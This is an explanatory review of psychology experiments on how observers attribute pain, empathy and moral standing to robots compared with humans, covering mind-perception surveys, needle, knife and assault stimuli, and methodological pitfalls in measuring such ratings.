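# How people attribute pain to robots compared with humans

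## What does it mean to attribute pain to a robot?

Pain attribution is an observer's judgement that someone or something else feels or could feel pain. People constantly make this judgement about one another, often about animals, and occasionally about machines. In 2015, Boston Dynamics published a video of its employees kicking Spot, a four-legged robot, to show how well it kept its balance. Many viewers called the kicks abusive, and the company has since added a notice to its videos saying that such treatment does not harm the robot. Psychologists study reactions like these by showing people a robot and a human in the same trouble and asking about both. They are studying the observers' judgements, not whether a robot could feel pain.

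*The morality of abusing a robot* (Bartneck and Keijsers, 2020) analysed the answers of 127 people, each of whom had watched videos of either a human or a robot undergoing 14 kinds of abuse, such as a kick in the back. The videos came from Corridor Digital, a special-effects company. It filmed an actor and then mapped a computer-generated version of Atlas, a humanoid robot, onto his movements, so the robot staggers just as the man did.

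An experimenter interested in pain would ask these viewers how much pain the target (whoever takes the blow) felt. Bartneck and Keijsers instead asked how acceptable the behaviour was, on a seven-point scale from "forbidden" to "required". The two questions sound similar, and a reader can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other.

### Four judgements about one kick

A viewer of the clip could be judging any of four things. The first is the target's perceived capacity for pain, meaning whether it can feel pain at all. Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, measured this by asking people how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, that a robot is capable of experiencing pain. The second is how much pain the target feels in this scene, which the viewer gives as a numerical pain intensity rating. The third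 is empathy, the viewer's own feeling for or with the target. *Differential Facial Articulacy in Robots and Humans Elicit Different Levels of Responsiveness* includes the questionnaire item "I felt sorry for X for what was going on". The fourth is the moral judgement that the kick was wrong.

A viewer may be certain that men can feel pain and that the robot Atlas cannot. She could still think that a particular kick hardly hurt the man, but she should rate the intensity of the robot's pain at zero, because it cannot feel any. Even so, she may wince when the robot is kicked and feel sorry for it, much as she would for a cartoon character.

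She may also think the kick is wrong. Bartneck and Keijsers give two reasons for this view that don't depend on the robot suffering: the act can reveal something bad about the person doing it, and abusing robots might encourage people to treat humans the same way. Kant similarly argued that cruelty to animals hardens a person towards other people, and Wieringa and colleagues describe a modern version of this argument about robots. People can also recognise pain without judging the act that caused it wrong or feeling sympathy. A nurse giving an injection knows that it hurts but does nothing wrong, and a spectator may see that a rival player is in pain without caring.

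In the kicking experiment, abuse of the human averaged 2.40 and abuse of the robot 2.53 on a seven-step scale where lower numbers mean less acceptable, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bartneck and Keijsers took this as a sign that viewers had humanised the robot, and argued that people who thought it incapable of pain should have judged the abuse less harshly. That follows only if the wrongness of a kick depends on the suffering it causes, and their own list of reasons gives grounds for doubting that premise. The lack of a significant difference also does not prove that people judged the two cases alike. When the researchers included the 39 participants they had originally excluded, mostly for finding the clips unrealistic, abuse of the robot was rated slightly more acceptable than abuse of the human, at the margin of statistical significance.

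Published work does not always separate the four. The summary of *Perceived pain of humans and robots*, a 2023 experiment with animated scenarios, calls it a study of empathy, although participants rated the intensity of the target's pain. In the questionnaire with the "felt sorry" item, answers to that item correlated with answers to "I thought it was nasty what happened in the clip", which is closer to a judgment of the act. Küster and Swiderska (2020) did treat perceived pain and empathy as separate variables in *Seeing the mind of robots*.

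### Experience and agency

Attributing pain to a robot is an example of what psychologists call mind perception, which means attributing mental capacities to something, rightly or wrongly. Most later work builds on *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), a web survey that examined whether people see only more or less mind in things, or see different kinds of mind.

Their survey had 13 characters. Seven were living humans, including a fetus, an infant, a man in a persistent vegetative state and the respondent. The others were a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a robot named Kismet. Respondents read a rather flattering description of Kismet as a "sociable" robot that picked up social signals and sent back "his own" through gaze, facial expression, posture and babbling.

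Each respondent chose one of eighteen mental capacities and compared the characters on it two at a time, for 78 pairs, marking on a five-point scale which of the two had more of it or whether they were equal. For pain, the question was which character is "more capable of experiencing physical or emotional pain" (Gray, Gray and Wegner, *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception*, 2007). Respondents were therefore comparing the characters' capacity for pain, not judging whether a character was in pain in a particular situation.

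The researchers used 2,399 completed surveys to compute each character's average score on each capacity. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of capacities whose scores rise and fall together. If characters who score high on hunger also score high on fear, for example, the two capacities probably reflect something in common. The analysis produced two groups. Gray and colleagues named the larger one experience, the capacity to feel and sense. It included 11 capacities, led by hunger, fear and pain, and accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in the scores. They named the other agency, the capacity to plan and act. It included seven capacities, among them self-control, memory and planning, and accounted for another 8 per cent.

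A loading measures how closely a capacity follows a dimension, with 1 as the maximum. Pain had a loading of .89 on experience and .41 on agency, so it belongs mainly to experience. Self-control had loadings of .18 on experience and .97 on agency. Grouping pain with experience also agrees with how specialists have defined it. The International Association for the Study of Pain long described pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience", and *Is Pain “All in your Mind”?* begins with that definition. What scientists would accept as evidence of pain in a machine is a separate question.

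People saw the robot Kismet as able to do a fair amount but feel almost nothing. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) describes its perceived agency as between that of a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child, and its perceived experience as roughly that of a dead person.

The 2007 survey compared characters in pairs, so it shows that people attribute less feeling to a robot than to almost any other character, but not how much they attribute to it. Ladak and colleagues instead asked 975 people in the United States to rate artificial and other entities from 0 to 100, measuring experience with one question about pain and one about pleasure. An adult human averaged 96.93. Among the 14 artificial systems, averages ranged from 4.86 for the Roomba vacuum cleaner to 16.87 for Jennie, a robot puppy built to comfort people. ChatGPT's score did not differ reliably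 from a rock's.

People have attributed more agency than experience to machines through several generations of them. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026), visitors to fairs, shopping venues and a museum rated AI in general at 4.24 out of 7 for agency and 2.31 for experience.

Researchers disagree about whether mind perception has two dimensions. In *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, Malle (2019) pointed out that several of the original capacities, such as consciousness and pride, fit both dimensions about equally well. With a longer list of capacities, he found three dimensions. In *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022) found only one, running from no mind to a highly developed mind.

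Malle's revision changes little for pain, because it mainly splits agency and still groups pain with hunger, anger and joy. A single dimension would be a bigger problem, because it could not describe something that thinks but does not feel. But Tzelios and colleagues used at most 11 capacities and included no robot among their entities (the nearest was Siri, Apple's voice assistant), so their result is weak evidence about robots, for which the two dimensions seem to separate most.

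### From feeling to being wronged

A moral patient is a being that can be wronged or helped, and so is owed some concern. A moral agent can do right or wrong, and so can be blamed. An infant is a moral patient but hardly a moral agent. Küster and Swiderska connect these roles to the two dimensions by reasoning that an agent must be able to act and a patient must be able to feel the effects. Pain is the obvious example, because it is hard to say how a blow harms something that feels nothing and has no other interests.

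The 2007 survey offers evidence that ordinary people think along these lines. Some respondents judged which of two characters they would find it more painful to harm. Gray and colleagues found that their answers correlated at 0.85 with experience and at only 0.26 with agency. Judgements of which character would more deserve punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. Correlations across 13 characters do not establish that seeing feeling in a thing makes people want to protect it. The harm question is also closer to empathy than to moral judgement, because respondents reported how bad they themselves would feel.

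Ladak and colleagues asked how wrong it would be to harm each entity and how much moral concern it deserves. Among the artificial systems, perceived experience predicted the answers more than twice as strongly as perceived agency. Yet the moral ratings were higher than the experience ratings. Jennie, for example, scored 35.92 for moral standing and 16.87 for experience. The exact gap is not a reliable measure, since the questions differ and even a rock scored 11.74 for moral standing, but it is consistent with the viewer who thinks Atlas feels nothing and still objects to the kick.

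Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human characteristics, especially a mind, to something that is not human. Dehumanisation is the denial or playing down of such characteristics. According to Küster and Swiderska, people can dehumanise others by likening them to animals, which mainly denies them agency, or to machines, which mainly denies them experience. They cite a study in which Italian participants saw Haitian disaster victims as animal-like and Japanese victims as machine-like. Researchers first used the term "dehumanisation" for the treatment of humans, but some now apply it to robots too, because they think a humanlike robot appears to have human qualities that an observer can add to or deny.

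### The same scene with a different target

A rating of a robot is hard to interpret without a rating of a human to compare it with. Bartneck and Keijsers describe an imaginary study that reports an empathy score of 3.07 out of 5 for an abused robot, and readers can't tell whether that is high without a human's score. The standard experiment therefore keeps the scene the same and changes only the agent type (human or robot), so any difference in ratings is probably due to that change. Some researchers show each participant both versions, and others randomly assign each participant to one.

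It is hard to compare how people respond to a robot and a human while keeping everything else the same. The actor in the kicking clips had to move stiffly so his movements would suit a robot, and the robot's version of one scene had added smoke and gunfire.

Most of these experiments vary something else alongside agent type, and their results come in two forms. A main effect is the average difference that one variable makes across all levels of the others. An interaction occurs when the effect of one variable depends on the level of another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that viewers rate the pain of a light shove at 40 for the human and 10 for the robot, and the pain of a hard kick at 70 and 40. The human's rating is 30 points higher both times, so there is a main effect of agent type and no interaction. If the robot's rating for the kick were only 15, the human's ratings would still be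 higher on average, but there would also be an interaction, because the difference would grow from 30 points for the shove to 55 for the kick.

In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) had 28 people rate how well words for agency and words for experience characterise typical humans and typical computers. Humans scored far higher than computers (7.20 against 1.26), and agency words scored somewhat higher than experience words. There was no interaction, as the gap between humans and computers was about as large for agency as for experience. This gives some reason to doubt that people think machines lack only feeling, though 28 raters are too few to settle the question.

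Studies usually find a main effect of agent type, with observers attributing less pain to a robot than to a human for the same harm. *Perceived pain of humans and robots* reports this result. The robot's average rating is rarely at the very bottom of the scale, but it is less clear how much this means, because participants in a study by Ladak and colleagues rated even a dinner plate's capacity for pain and pleasure at 3.64 out of 100.

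## Do people rate a robot's pain lower than a human's in the same scene?

People usually rate a robot's pain lower than a human's in the same scene, but often only slightly. The evidence is better for physical harm than for emotional harm, partly because researchers who study robots' hurt feelings have asked more about exclusion and embarrassment than about pain.

### Thirty-two animated scenes

The most direct test is *Perceived pain of humans and robots*, an experiment by four researchers at Bilkent University in Ankara. They made 32 short animated videos of a human or a robot in a painful situation, and 90 people rated how intense the character's pain was. The researchers also varied whether an object or a person caused the pain and whether the pain was physical or emotional.

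Participants rated the humans' pain higher than the robots'. They also rated emotional pain higher when an object caused it than when a person did. For physical pain, the source made no significant difference.

The result for emotional pain is a little odd, since most people would probably expect an insult or a rejection to hurt more than anything an object can do. The published summary has no examples of the scenes, so it is hard to tell how an object caused emotional pain. Perhaps the target lost or broke something precious, and these events may have been worse than the ones in which a person caused the pain. Physical pain makes it easier to keep the event the same, because a book can fall on someone's foot or another person can drop it there.

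The conference proceedings contain only a one-page abstract of the experiment, without average ratings, effect sizes or the length of the rating scale. People rated the robots lower, but the abstract doesn't show whether those ratings were slightly lower or close to zero. It also mentions no interaction involving agent type. The researchers may have tested for one and found nothing, or left the result out for lack of space.

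The gap between ratings of human and robot pain could easily depend on the type of pain. It might be smaller for physical pain, because a robot with sensors in its hand might seem capable of something like physical pain while having no feelings to hurt. Or it might be smaller for emotional pain, because physical pain seems to require flesh and nerves, whereas a character that talks and reacts can seem lonely whatever it is made of. The Ankara experiment had the right design to settle this, but the abstract doesn't include the result.

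### Needles and faces

A more recent experiment can be used to estimate the size of the difference. In *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*, Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026) showed people photographs of human and robot faces with a needle stuck in them.

The ten human faces came from a collection that psychologists often use to study emotion. Five were women and five were men; six were white, three Black and one Asian. The ten robot faces came from a database of photographs of real robots. The researchers picked robots with recognisable facial features, avoided cute ones because they might provoke strong feelings, and cropped the pictures to the head and shoulders to resemble the human portraits. Every human had a neutral expression and a closed mouth, to match the robots' blank faces.

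The researchers then edited each photograph to make two more versions, for a total of 60 pictures including the originals. In one version, a syringe needle enters the face. To show the needle going in, they added a slight dent to the human skin and a crack, presumably in the robots' hard surfaces. In the other version, a cotton swab touches the face, with a faint red glow at the point of contact. They intended the needle to look painful and the swab to look pleasant.

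Before collecting the main ratings, the researchers checked that the pictures worked. They recruited 63 adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to type one to five words for what the human or robot in each picture was feeling. The table below gives the ten most common words for each target when the picture included a needle. A dash means the word was not in that target's top ten.

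| Word | Human faces (1,546 words in all) | Robot faces (1,550 words in all) |
|---|---|---|
| pain | 167 | 179 |
| sad | 110 | 74 |
| fear | 60 | 101 |
| hurt | 51 | 82 |
| sadness | 43 | 40 |
| annoyed | 36 | – |
| anger | 35 | 39 |
| calm | 33 | – |
| neutral | 32 | – |
| upset | 32 | 31 |
| broken | – | 35 |
| surprise | – | 34 |
| angry | – | 32 |

"Pain" and "hurt" together make up about 17 per cent of the words for the robots and 14 per cent of those for the humans. These counts alone would suggest that people see at least as much pain in a robot as in a human.

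There are three reasons not to read them that way. The researchers asked what the target was feeling, which assumes that it was feeling something. They also removed answers such as "x" and "NA" as invalid. Some of those answers probably came from people in a hurry, but someone who thinks a robot feels nothing could also sensibly type "NA". Finally, the counts measure how readily people think of a word, not how much pain they attribute to the target. The same person could write "pain" under both pictures and think the human was suffering far more.

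The blank expressions may also have mattered. A person with a needle in her face would normally wince, so a neutral expression suggests that it doesn't hurt much. The words "calm" and "neutral" both appear in the list for humans. A robot's face often can't move, so a blank expression doesn't suggest that the robot is unhurt. People also used the word "broken" 35 times for the robots, so some of them may have been describing damage rather than pain.

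The swab did not work as planned. Chin and colleagues scored how positive or negative each word was, using a published list of ratings for English words, and the words for the swab pictures were more negative than those for the untouched faces. People even wrote "pain" 29 times for robots with a swab against their faces. The researchers suspected that the swab was hard to recognise and dropped it from the main experiment. Their survey also included ratings of pain and pleasure from 0 to 10, which would have allowed a direct comparison between humans and robots, but they analysed only the words.

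The analysed ratings came from 39 students at the University of Denver, who wore caps that recorded their brain activity. Each picture appeared for two seconds, and the students rated how much pain the face was feeling from 1 ("no pain") to 5 ("a lot of pain"). Each student saw 60 pictures of each of four kinds: humans with a needle, humans without one, robots with a needle and robots without one.

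The students rated faces with a needle as feeling more pain than faces without one, and human faces as feeling more pain than robot faces. Chin and colleagues report F(1, 38) = 11.08 and p = .002 for the difference between humans and robots. The F statistic compares the size of an average difference with how much that difference varies between participants. The p-value means that if people rated humans and robots alike, a difference at least this large would turn up in about two of every thousand experiments.

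Neither number is an effect size, but it is possible to derive one from them. In a design where everyone rates both targets, dividing F by the number of participants and taking the square root gives the average difference in units of its own standard deviation, which is a measure of how much the difference varies between people:

√(11.08 / 39) ≈ 0.53

This is a medium-sized effect by the usual rules of thumb. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 70 per cent of students rated the humans' pain higher overall, and the rest rated the robots' pain at least as high. The estimate is rough because it comes from only 39 people, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. The same calculation for the needle gives 1.11, so the needle affected the ratings about twice as much as whether the face was human.

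The most surprising result is that the needle raised the robots' pain ratings by almost exactly as much as the humans' (interaction between agent type and needle, F(1, 38) = 0.00, p = .997). Students therefore rated humans as feeling more pain than robots by almost the same margin even when nothing was touching either of them, which raises the question of what their ratings measured. With a sample of 39, the result is still compatible with a modest interaction in either direction, up to about 0.3 on the scale used above.

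The students' empathy, measured with a standard questionnaire, did not explain their ratings. None of the questionnaire's four scales, which included concern for other people and distress when others are in trouble, correlated significantly with the ratings of humans or robots with a needle. For robots, the correlations ranged from -.11 to .08. This fits the distinction between attributing pain and feeling empathy. Students who gave high ratings to humans with a needle also tended to give high ratings to robots with a needle (r = .48).

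### Knives, ropes and plastic bags

The missing interaction is harder to accept because Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015) did find one, using photographs of hands, in *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*. Their 15 participants, most of them men, saw a human or robot hand from the owner's point of view in everyday accidents, such as a knife cutting a finger. The researchers also made a harmless version of each picture, for example by moving the knife a short distance away.

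After a brain-recording session, participants looked at all the pictures again without a time limit. They rated how much pain the owner of the hand felt and how unpleasant they found the picture, using a line roughly equivalent to a 0 to 100 scale. Both ratings were higher for painful pictures, such as those of a finger being cut, than for harmless ones, and the difference was larger for human hands than for robot hands.

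Many differences between the two experiments might explain the conflict. A knife cutting a finger is more obviously painful than a needle touching an expressionless face, so the ratings for the human and the robot have more room to differ. Suzuki's participants also had a finer scale and no time limit, while Chin's had two seconds to press one of five buttons. But Suzuki's sample of 15 people was very small, and the robot pictures may have been harder to interpret. The robot hand was larger and had less colour contrast, and in a separate test people took longer to decide whether a picture of it showed something painful. Suzuki and colleagues argue that this can't explain their brain recordings, but it could still have lowered the pain ratings a little.

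In all the experiments so far, each participant judged both humans and robots. This makes the comparison more sensitive, but it also makes it obvious to participants. Someone who has just rated a man's pain at 4 may rate a robot's at 3 in the same position mainly because she thinks the two ought to differ. Showing each participant either a human or a robot, but not both, is one way to avoid this problem.

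In *Robots Need the Ability to Navigate Abusive Interactions*, Garcia Goo, Winkle and colleagues (2022) made this comparison with 417 people, mostly Hispanic students in Texas. Each watched one of four 11-second videos in which a man pushes a victim against a table and suffocates the victim, first with a plastic bag and then with a rope around the neck. The victim was a man, a woman or NAO, a small humanoid robot that the researchers presented as male in one video and female in another. Everyone in the videos faced away from the camera and nobody spoke, so viewers could not compare facial expressions or cries.

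One of the questionnaire's scales combines three items on whether the victim seemed to be in pain, frightened and suffering. The researchers call this scale "empathy", but it is closer to a measure of attributed pain, because the items ask about the victim's feelings and not the viewer's. On this scale, where positive scores mean agreement, the human victims averaged 0.46 and the robot 0.23, a difference of 0.34 standard deviations. The difference does not depend on seeing a human and a robot side by side. On average, people mildly agreed that the robot seemed to be suffering.

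They did so even though a robot doesn't breathe and so can't be suffocated with a plastic bag. The researchers kept the attacker's actions the same, but those actions don't threaten a robot as they do a person. Viewers who think about this have a reason to rate the robot lower that is unrelated to its mind. The scene may also seem slightly absurd with a robot in it. Men who saw NAO attacked found the video more amusing than men who saw a human attacked, although the other participants showed no such difference.

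Garcia Goo and colleagues separately measured viewers' own reactions. Viewers felt more sympathy for the human victims than for the robot, by 0.48 standard deviations, and found the human videos somewhat more distressing, by 0.23 standard deviations. But the two groups scored almost the same on a general questionnaire about negative mood. Whether people respond more strongly to the human therefore depends on which response the researcher measures, even among viewers of the same video.

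### Exclusion and embarrassment

The Ankara team did not report separate emotional pain ratings for robots and humans. Two other teams studied related feelings and reached different results.

Marinucci, Pagliaro and colleagues (2025), in *How low can you still go?*, studied ostracism, or being ignored or left out by a group. Psychologists often study it with Cyberball, a computer game in which players throw a ball to one another and can leave one player out. In the first of three experiments, 140 people watched a game in which human players included or excluded a robot. Those who saw the robot excluded attributed more negative emotions to it and thought the exclusion threatened its psychological needs, which in ostracism research include belonging and self-esteem. They also felt worse themselves and thought less of the human players.

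The second experiment, with 172 people, added a human for comparison. Participants did not respond differently to an excluded human than to an excluded robot. In a third experiment, 238 people saw the exclusion happen on social media, and their responses did not depend on whether the robot had humanlike features.

The experiments measured both the feelings that observers attributed and the observers' own, so the lack of a difference can't be explained only by people feeling sorry for a robot that they believe feels nothing. But the researchers asked about negative emotions and threatened needs, not pain, and the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. If half of the 172 participants saw an excluded human and half saw an excluded robot, and the true difference was as large as the one in the suffocation videos, a simple comparison of the two groups would still miss it about four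 times in ten. If some participants watched a game without exclusion, the chance of missing it was even higher.

Being left out of a game could also be really different from being stabbed, because it requires no body and a viewer can see it from the pattern of throws alone. Marinucci and colleagues suggest that people have a system for detecting ostracism that reacts even when the victim is a robot. Such a system would explain why observers felt bad whoever was excluded, and why the robot's looks did not matter. It explains less well why they attributed equally bad feelings to the robot, because a person can notice that a robot is getting no throws without concluding that it minds.

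Hapuarachchi, Higashihata and colleagues (2023) got a very different result for embarrassment in *Empathic embarrassment towards non-human agents in virtual environments*. At Toyohashi University of Technology in Japan, 24 people, 22 of them men, wore virtual reality headsets and watched a human or robot character bump into an automatic door, stumble in a crowd, doze off in class or dance badly in front of an audience. In harmless versions of these scenes, the character waited for the door, picked something up, raised a hand in class or danced just as badly in an empty space.

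After each scene, participants rated their own feeling and the feeling they thought the character had, on a seven-point scale from "extremely embarrassing" to "extremely proud". The second rating corresponds to attributed pain. Participants attributed more embarrassment to the robot after a mishap than after a harmless scene, but considerably more to the human than to the robot after the same mishap.

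The difference between the human and the robot seems to be much larger for embarrassment after a mishap than for the needle photographs. Partial eta squared, an effect size that runs from 0 to 1, increases as an effect grows relative to the variation it doesn't explain. It was .70 for the mishap and, calculated from the published F value, .23 for the needle photographs. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Hapuarachchi and colleagues converted the ratings to ranks before analysing them, and the figure for the needle photographs averages over faces with and without a needle.

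Participants themselves felt more embarrassed with the human character than with the robot (p = .009). There was no interaction, so the difference was about the same whether or not the character had done anything embarrassing. In their discussion, the researchers write that participants' own embarrassment did not differ significantly between the human and the robot, but this contradicts their analysis, which is more reliable.

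The difference in attributed embarrassment may be large partly because embarrassment requires more mental abilities than pain does. As Hapuarachchi and colleagues point out, a character can be embarrassed only if it knows that others are watching and can judge itself. A newborn baby, for example, can be in pain but can hardly be embarrassed. If this is right, the experiment overstates the difference in the pain people would attribute to a human and a robot. But the ostracism result then becomes harder to explain, since feeling rejected also seems to require some awareness of oneself and others.

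The scenes themselves may also have contributed. The researchers showed the same scenes to another 24 men and asked how far they had responded as if the events were real. Their ratings were higher after a human's mishap than after a robot's. It is less clear, for instance, why a robot would doze off in class than why a student would. The dance scenes had a different problem, because participants rated dancing badly before an audience as no more embarrassing than dancing badly alone.

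### How consistent and how large is the difference?

All four experiments that asked about physical pain suggest that people attribute less of it to robots than to humans. People rated robots' pain lower in animations, photographs of faces and a film of an assault, and a knife raised the rating of a robot hand less than that of a human hand. The researchers worked in Turkey, the United States and Japan and used different robots and scales, so a quirk of one set of pictures is unlikely to explain the agreement. However, students made up most or all of the participants in at least three of the four experiments, and researchers may be less likely to publish an experiment that found no difference. Apart from the Ankara result, which combines physical and emotional pain, one experiment on emotional harm found lower ratings for robots and one did not.

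Only two of the experiments on physical harm allow an estimate of how large the gap between robot and human ratings is. The estimates are 0.53 for the needle photographs and 0.34 for the suffocation videos, but they are not directly comparable. The first is the average gap divided by how much the gap varies between people, and the second is the average gap divided by how much the ratings themselves vary. Chin and colleagues published the correlations between their ratings, so 0.53 can be roughly converted to the second measure. Assuming that the four kinds of picture produced equally varied ratings, it becomes about 0.4, close to the estimate from the videos.

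A difference of this size is easy to detect in a large group but is a poor guide to how any one person will rate the pain. If one viewer of the human and one viewer of the robot were picked at random, the viewer of the human would give the higher pain rating about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference.

That difference is much smaller than the one people report when they rate what humans and machines can feel in general. In the survey by Ladak and colleagues, even the highest-rated machine scored about 80 points below an adult human on a 100-point scale. These studies used different scales and machines, but Garcia Goo and colleagues found a similar contrast within a single experiment. When their viewers rated the victim's capacity for experience, the human and the robot differed by 0.76 standard deviations, about twice as much as on the items about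 seeming to suffer.

The robot averaged -0.49 on that questionnaire, so viewers tended to deny that it could feel. They also slightly tended to deny this of the human victims, who averaged -0.20, so the scale's zero point does not reliably separate feeling from not feeling. Still, the same viewers agreed on average that NAO seemed to be in pain.

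## What do pain ratings of robots measure?

The viewers' answers about NAO suggest that a pain rating reflects more than what people believe about robots. It also depends on how the researchers show the harm, how they word the question and what else the person has just rated. These choices can make the gap between robot and human look larger or smaller than it is, and sometimes create a gap on their own.

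### Offset or discount?

Robots can get lower average pain ratings than humans for two reasons. People might rate robots lower in general, whether or not anything has happened to them (an offset), or they might think the same injury hurts a robot less (a discount). The invented ratings below, on a scale from 0 to 100, illustrate each.

| Invented example | Target | Uninjured | Injured | Added by the injury | Average |
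|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | Human | 20 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Offset | Robot | 10 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Discount | Human | 20 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Discount | Robot | 20 | 40 | 20 | 30 |

The interaction is the amount that the injury adds for the human minus the amount that it adds for the robot:

Offset: (60 − 20) − (50 − 10) = 0

Discount: (60 − 20) − (40 − 20) = 20

The human's average is 10 points higher in both examples, so the main effect of agent type alone cannot distinguish an offset from a discount. Showing only injured targets doesn't help, because the robot scores lower in both cases and there are no ratings of uninjured targets to compare against. Every suffocation video showed an attack, and the abstract of the Ankara experiment mentions only painful scenes, so neither result can distinguish the two.

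The result of the 2026 face study by Chin and colleagues resembles the offset, because the needle raised the robots' ratings as much as the humans'. Summarizing this as "robots feel less pain" is misleading if it suggests that the students thought the needle hurt the robots less. The ratings show no discount, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest one.

The researchers' earlier word survey may help explain the offset. Seven of the ten most common words for the untouched human faces were negative, including "bored", "sad" and "annoyed". Only two of the ten for the untouched robots were negative ("sad" and "fear"), and the rest included "neutral", "alert" and "happy". Different people supplied the words and the ratings, and boredom isn't pain, but someone who thinks a face looks unhappy might well rate its pain slightly above the minimum.

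Suzuki's results with photographs of hands fit the discount better, because the knife raised the human hand's rating more than the robot hand's. The two experiments' results may differ partly because a hand can't look bored.

The comparison also depends on the scale, because the step from 10 to 20 may not represent as much pain as the step from 50 to 60. On a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios, the injury in the offset example seems to affect the robot more, since it triples the human's rating and multiplies the robot's by five. In the discount example, the human and the robot start at the same rating and end at different ones, and this remains true however the scale is transformed, as long as higher ratings still mean more pain. An experimenter who wants to show a discount should therefore find a harmless scene in which the human and the robot get the same rating, and then injure both.

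### What counts as the same injury?

Text makes it easiest to keep a scene the same, because the researcher can replace "man" with "robot" and change nothing else. But each reader then imagines a different robot, and the wording can imply things about it. In one story that Wieringa and colleagues used, a man stabs a scalpel into a robot's sensors. The word "sensors" suggests that the robot might feel the blade, and the researchers acknowledge that this could have interfered with their comparison of robots with and without emotional abilities. They also had to give the attacker a motive, which a film could leave out.

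Photographs show participants what the target looks like, but the injuries to humans and robots still aren't equal. In Chin's pictures, the needle dents a person's skin but cracks a robot's surface, which, unlike skin, can't heal. Drawing a neat hole in the robot would make the pictures more alike, but people would still know what a needle in the cheek feels like and have no similar experience with plastic or metal. Researchers could partly solve this by asking a separate group to rate how badly each target is damaged, then comparing injuries rated equally serious.

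A still picture may also make a robot's expression harder to read. In *Can a Humanoid Face be Expressive?*, 15 people tried to identify a humanoid robot's expressions from photographs, from a 3D model and from the robot itself. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.51 for the photographs, 0.64 for the model and 0.65 for the physical robot. With so few people, the lower score for photographs could be due to chance.

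Animators can give a human and a robot identical movements, but neither drawing can feel anything, so viewers have to pretend that both can. Film has a less obvious problem, because researchers can really put a plastic bag over a robot's head, but the human victim has to act. Viewers who realise this are comparing real treatment of a robot with staged treatment of a person.

A robot in the room is the most realistic option but the hardest to compare with a human, because ethics committees would not let researchers injure a volunteer. Live experiments therefore tend to compare a robot with another robot or with a picture of the same robot.

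*Poor Thing! Would You Feel Sorry for a Simulated Robot?* (Seo, Geiskkovitch and colleagues, 2015) reports the second comparison, made at the University of Manitoba. The 39 participants played Sudoku with NAO, which a hidden operator controlled. Some met the real robot, some met an animated copy on a screen, and some saw the copy standing on a live video image of the table in front of them. After about five minutes of friendly conversation, the robot began to twitch, stutter and talk nonsense. It later said it had a computer virus and was afraid that a repair would erase its memory. A researcher came in, acting bored, and pretended to reset it by pressing a button on its head. About ten seconds later, the robot introduced itself in a different voice and asked for the participant's name.

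Participants rated how strongly they felt each of 24 emotions, such as "sympathetic" and "upset", for a total between 24 and 120. The total averaged 66 for the physical robot, 56 for the copy on the video image and 55 for the copy on the screen. The average for the physical robot was significantly higher than either of the others.

In a separate check of the method, people who played with a real NAO that never broke down had also averaged 55. Seo and colleagues point out that the simulated robot's misfortune may therefore have moved people no more than an uneventful game of Sudoku. However, the breakdown group in that check and the physical-robot group in the main comparison were probably the same people, since both had 12 members, a mean of 66 and a standard deviation of 16. If those 12 happened to be unusually soft-hearted, both results are too high.

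The simulated robots also took up less of the participants' view and made no gear noise. More importantly for pain, the questionnaire measured the participants' own feelings, and losing one's memory is sad but not necessarily painful. The experiment suggests that people feel sorrier for a robot in the room than for a simulated one, but it didn't test whether they would attribute more pain to it.

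Later work has not settled this. *Can empathy affect the attribution of mental states to robots?* (Gena, Manini and colleagues, 2023) reused the story with 32 students in Turin, but all of them met a physical NAO. *Virtual reality check* (Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme, 2023) compared a museum robot in person, in virtual reality and on a screen, and found no difference in trust or engagement. Trusting a museum robot is different from pitying a frightened one, so the two results don't conflict. To test this properly for pain, researchers would need to injure the same robot in the same way, live for some people and on film for others, and ask them how much it hurt.

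### How much pain, or any at all?

The question "How much pain is the robot feeling?" assumes that the robot feels some pain. The best defence of the question is that most scales start at "no pain", so people who reject the assumption can choose that rating.

Even so, the assumption may raise people's ratings. In the online survey by Chin and colleagues, participants rated pain on a slider that started at the midpoint, labelled "a moderate amount". Anyone who didn't move it would have recorded moderate pain for a robot. Chin and colleagues did not analyse these ratings.

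Asking whether a robot is capable of pain avoids the assumption and produces low ratings, with group averages from 1.3 to 3.0 on a seven-point scale in Wieringa's experiments. But this question is ambiguous too, because a person who answers 3 might think that the robot feels a little pain or that it probably feels none. A yes-or-no question followed by a confidence rating would distinguish these views.

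Researchers could test how much the assumption matters by randomly varying whether people rate the intensity of a target's pain before or after answering whether it can feel pain. If answering that question first lowers intensity ratings for robots but doesn't change them for humans, some of the pain people attribute to robots must depend on not having been asked whether robots can feel it. This wouldn't establish which order gives more sincere answers, because asking about capacity may remind people that they are supposed to be sensible about robots.

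### Pain in the story

A participant may also be describing a character that the robot depicts. Clark and Fischer (2022), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, argue that people understand a social robot much as they understand a puppet or an actor on stage. They see a physical machine, take it as a depiction, and imagine the character it depicts. An audience can be horrified when Hamlet kills Polonius while knowing that the actor is unharmed. Similarly, "the robot is in pain" could be true of the character even if the person who says it believes that the machine feels nothing. This would explain how viewers of the suffocation videos could deny that NAO had feelings but agree that it seemed to suffer.

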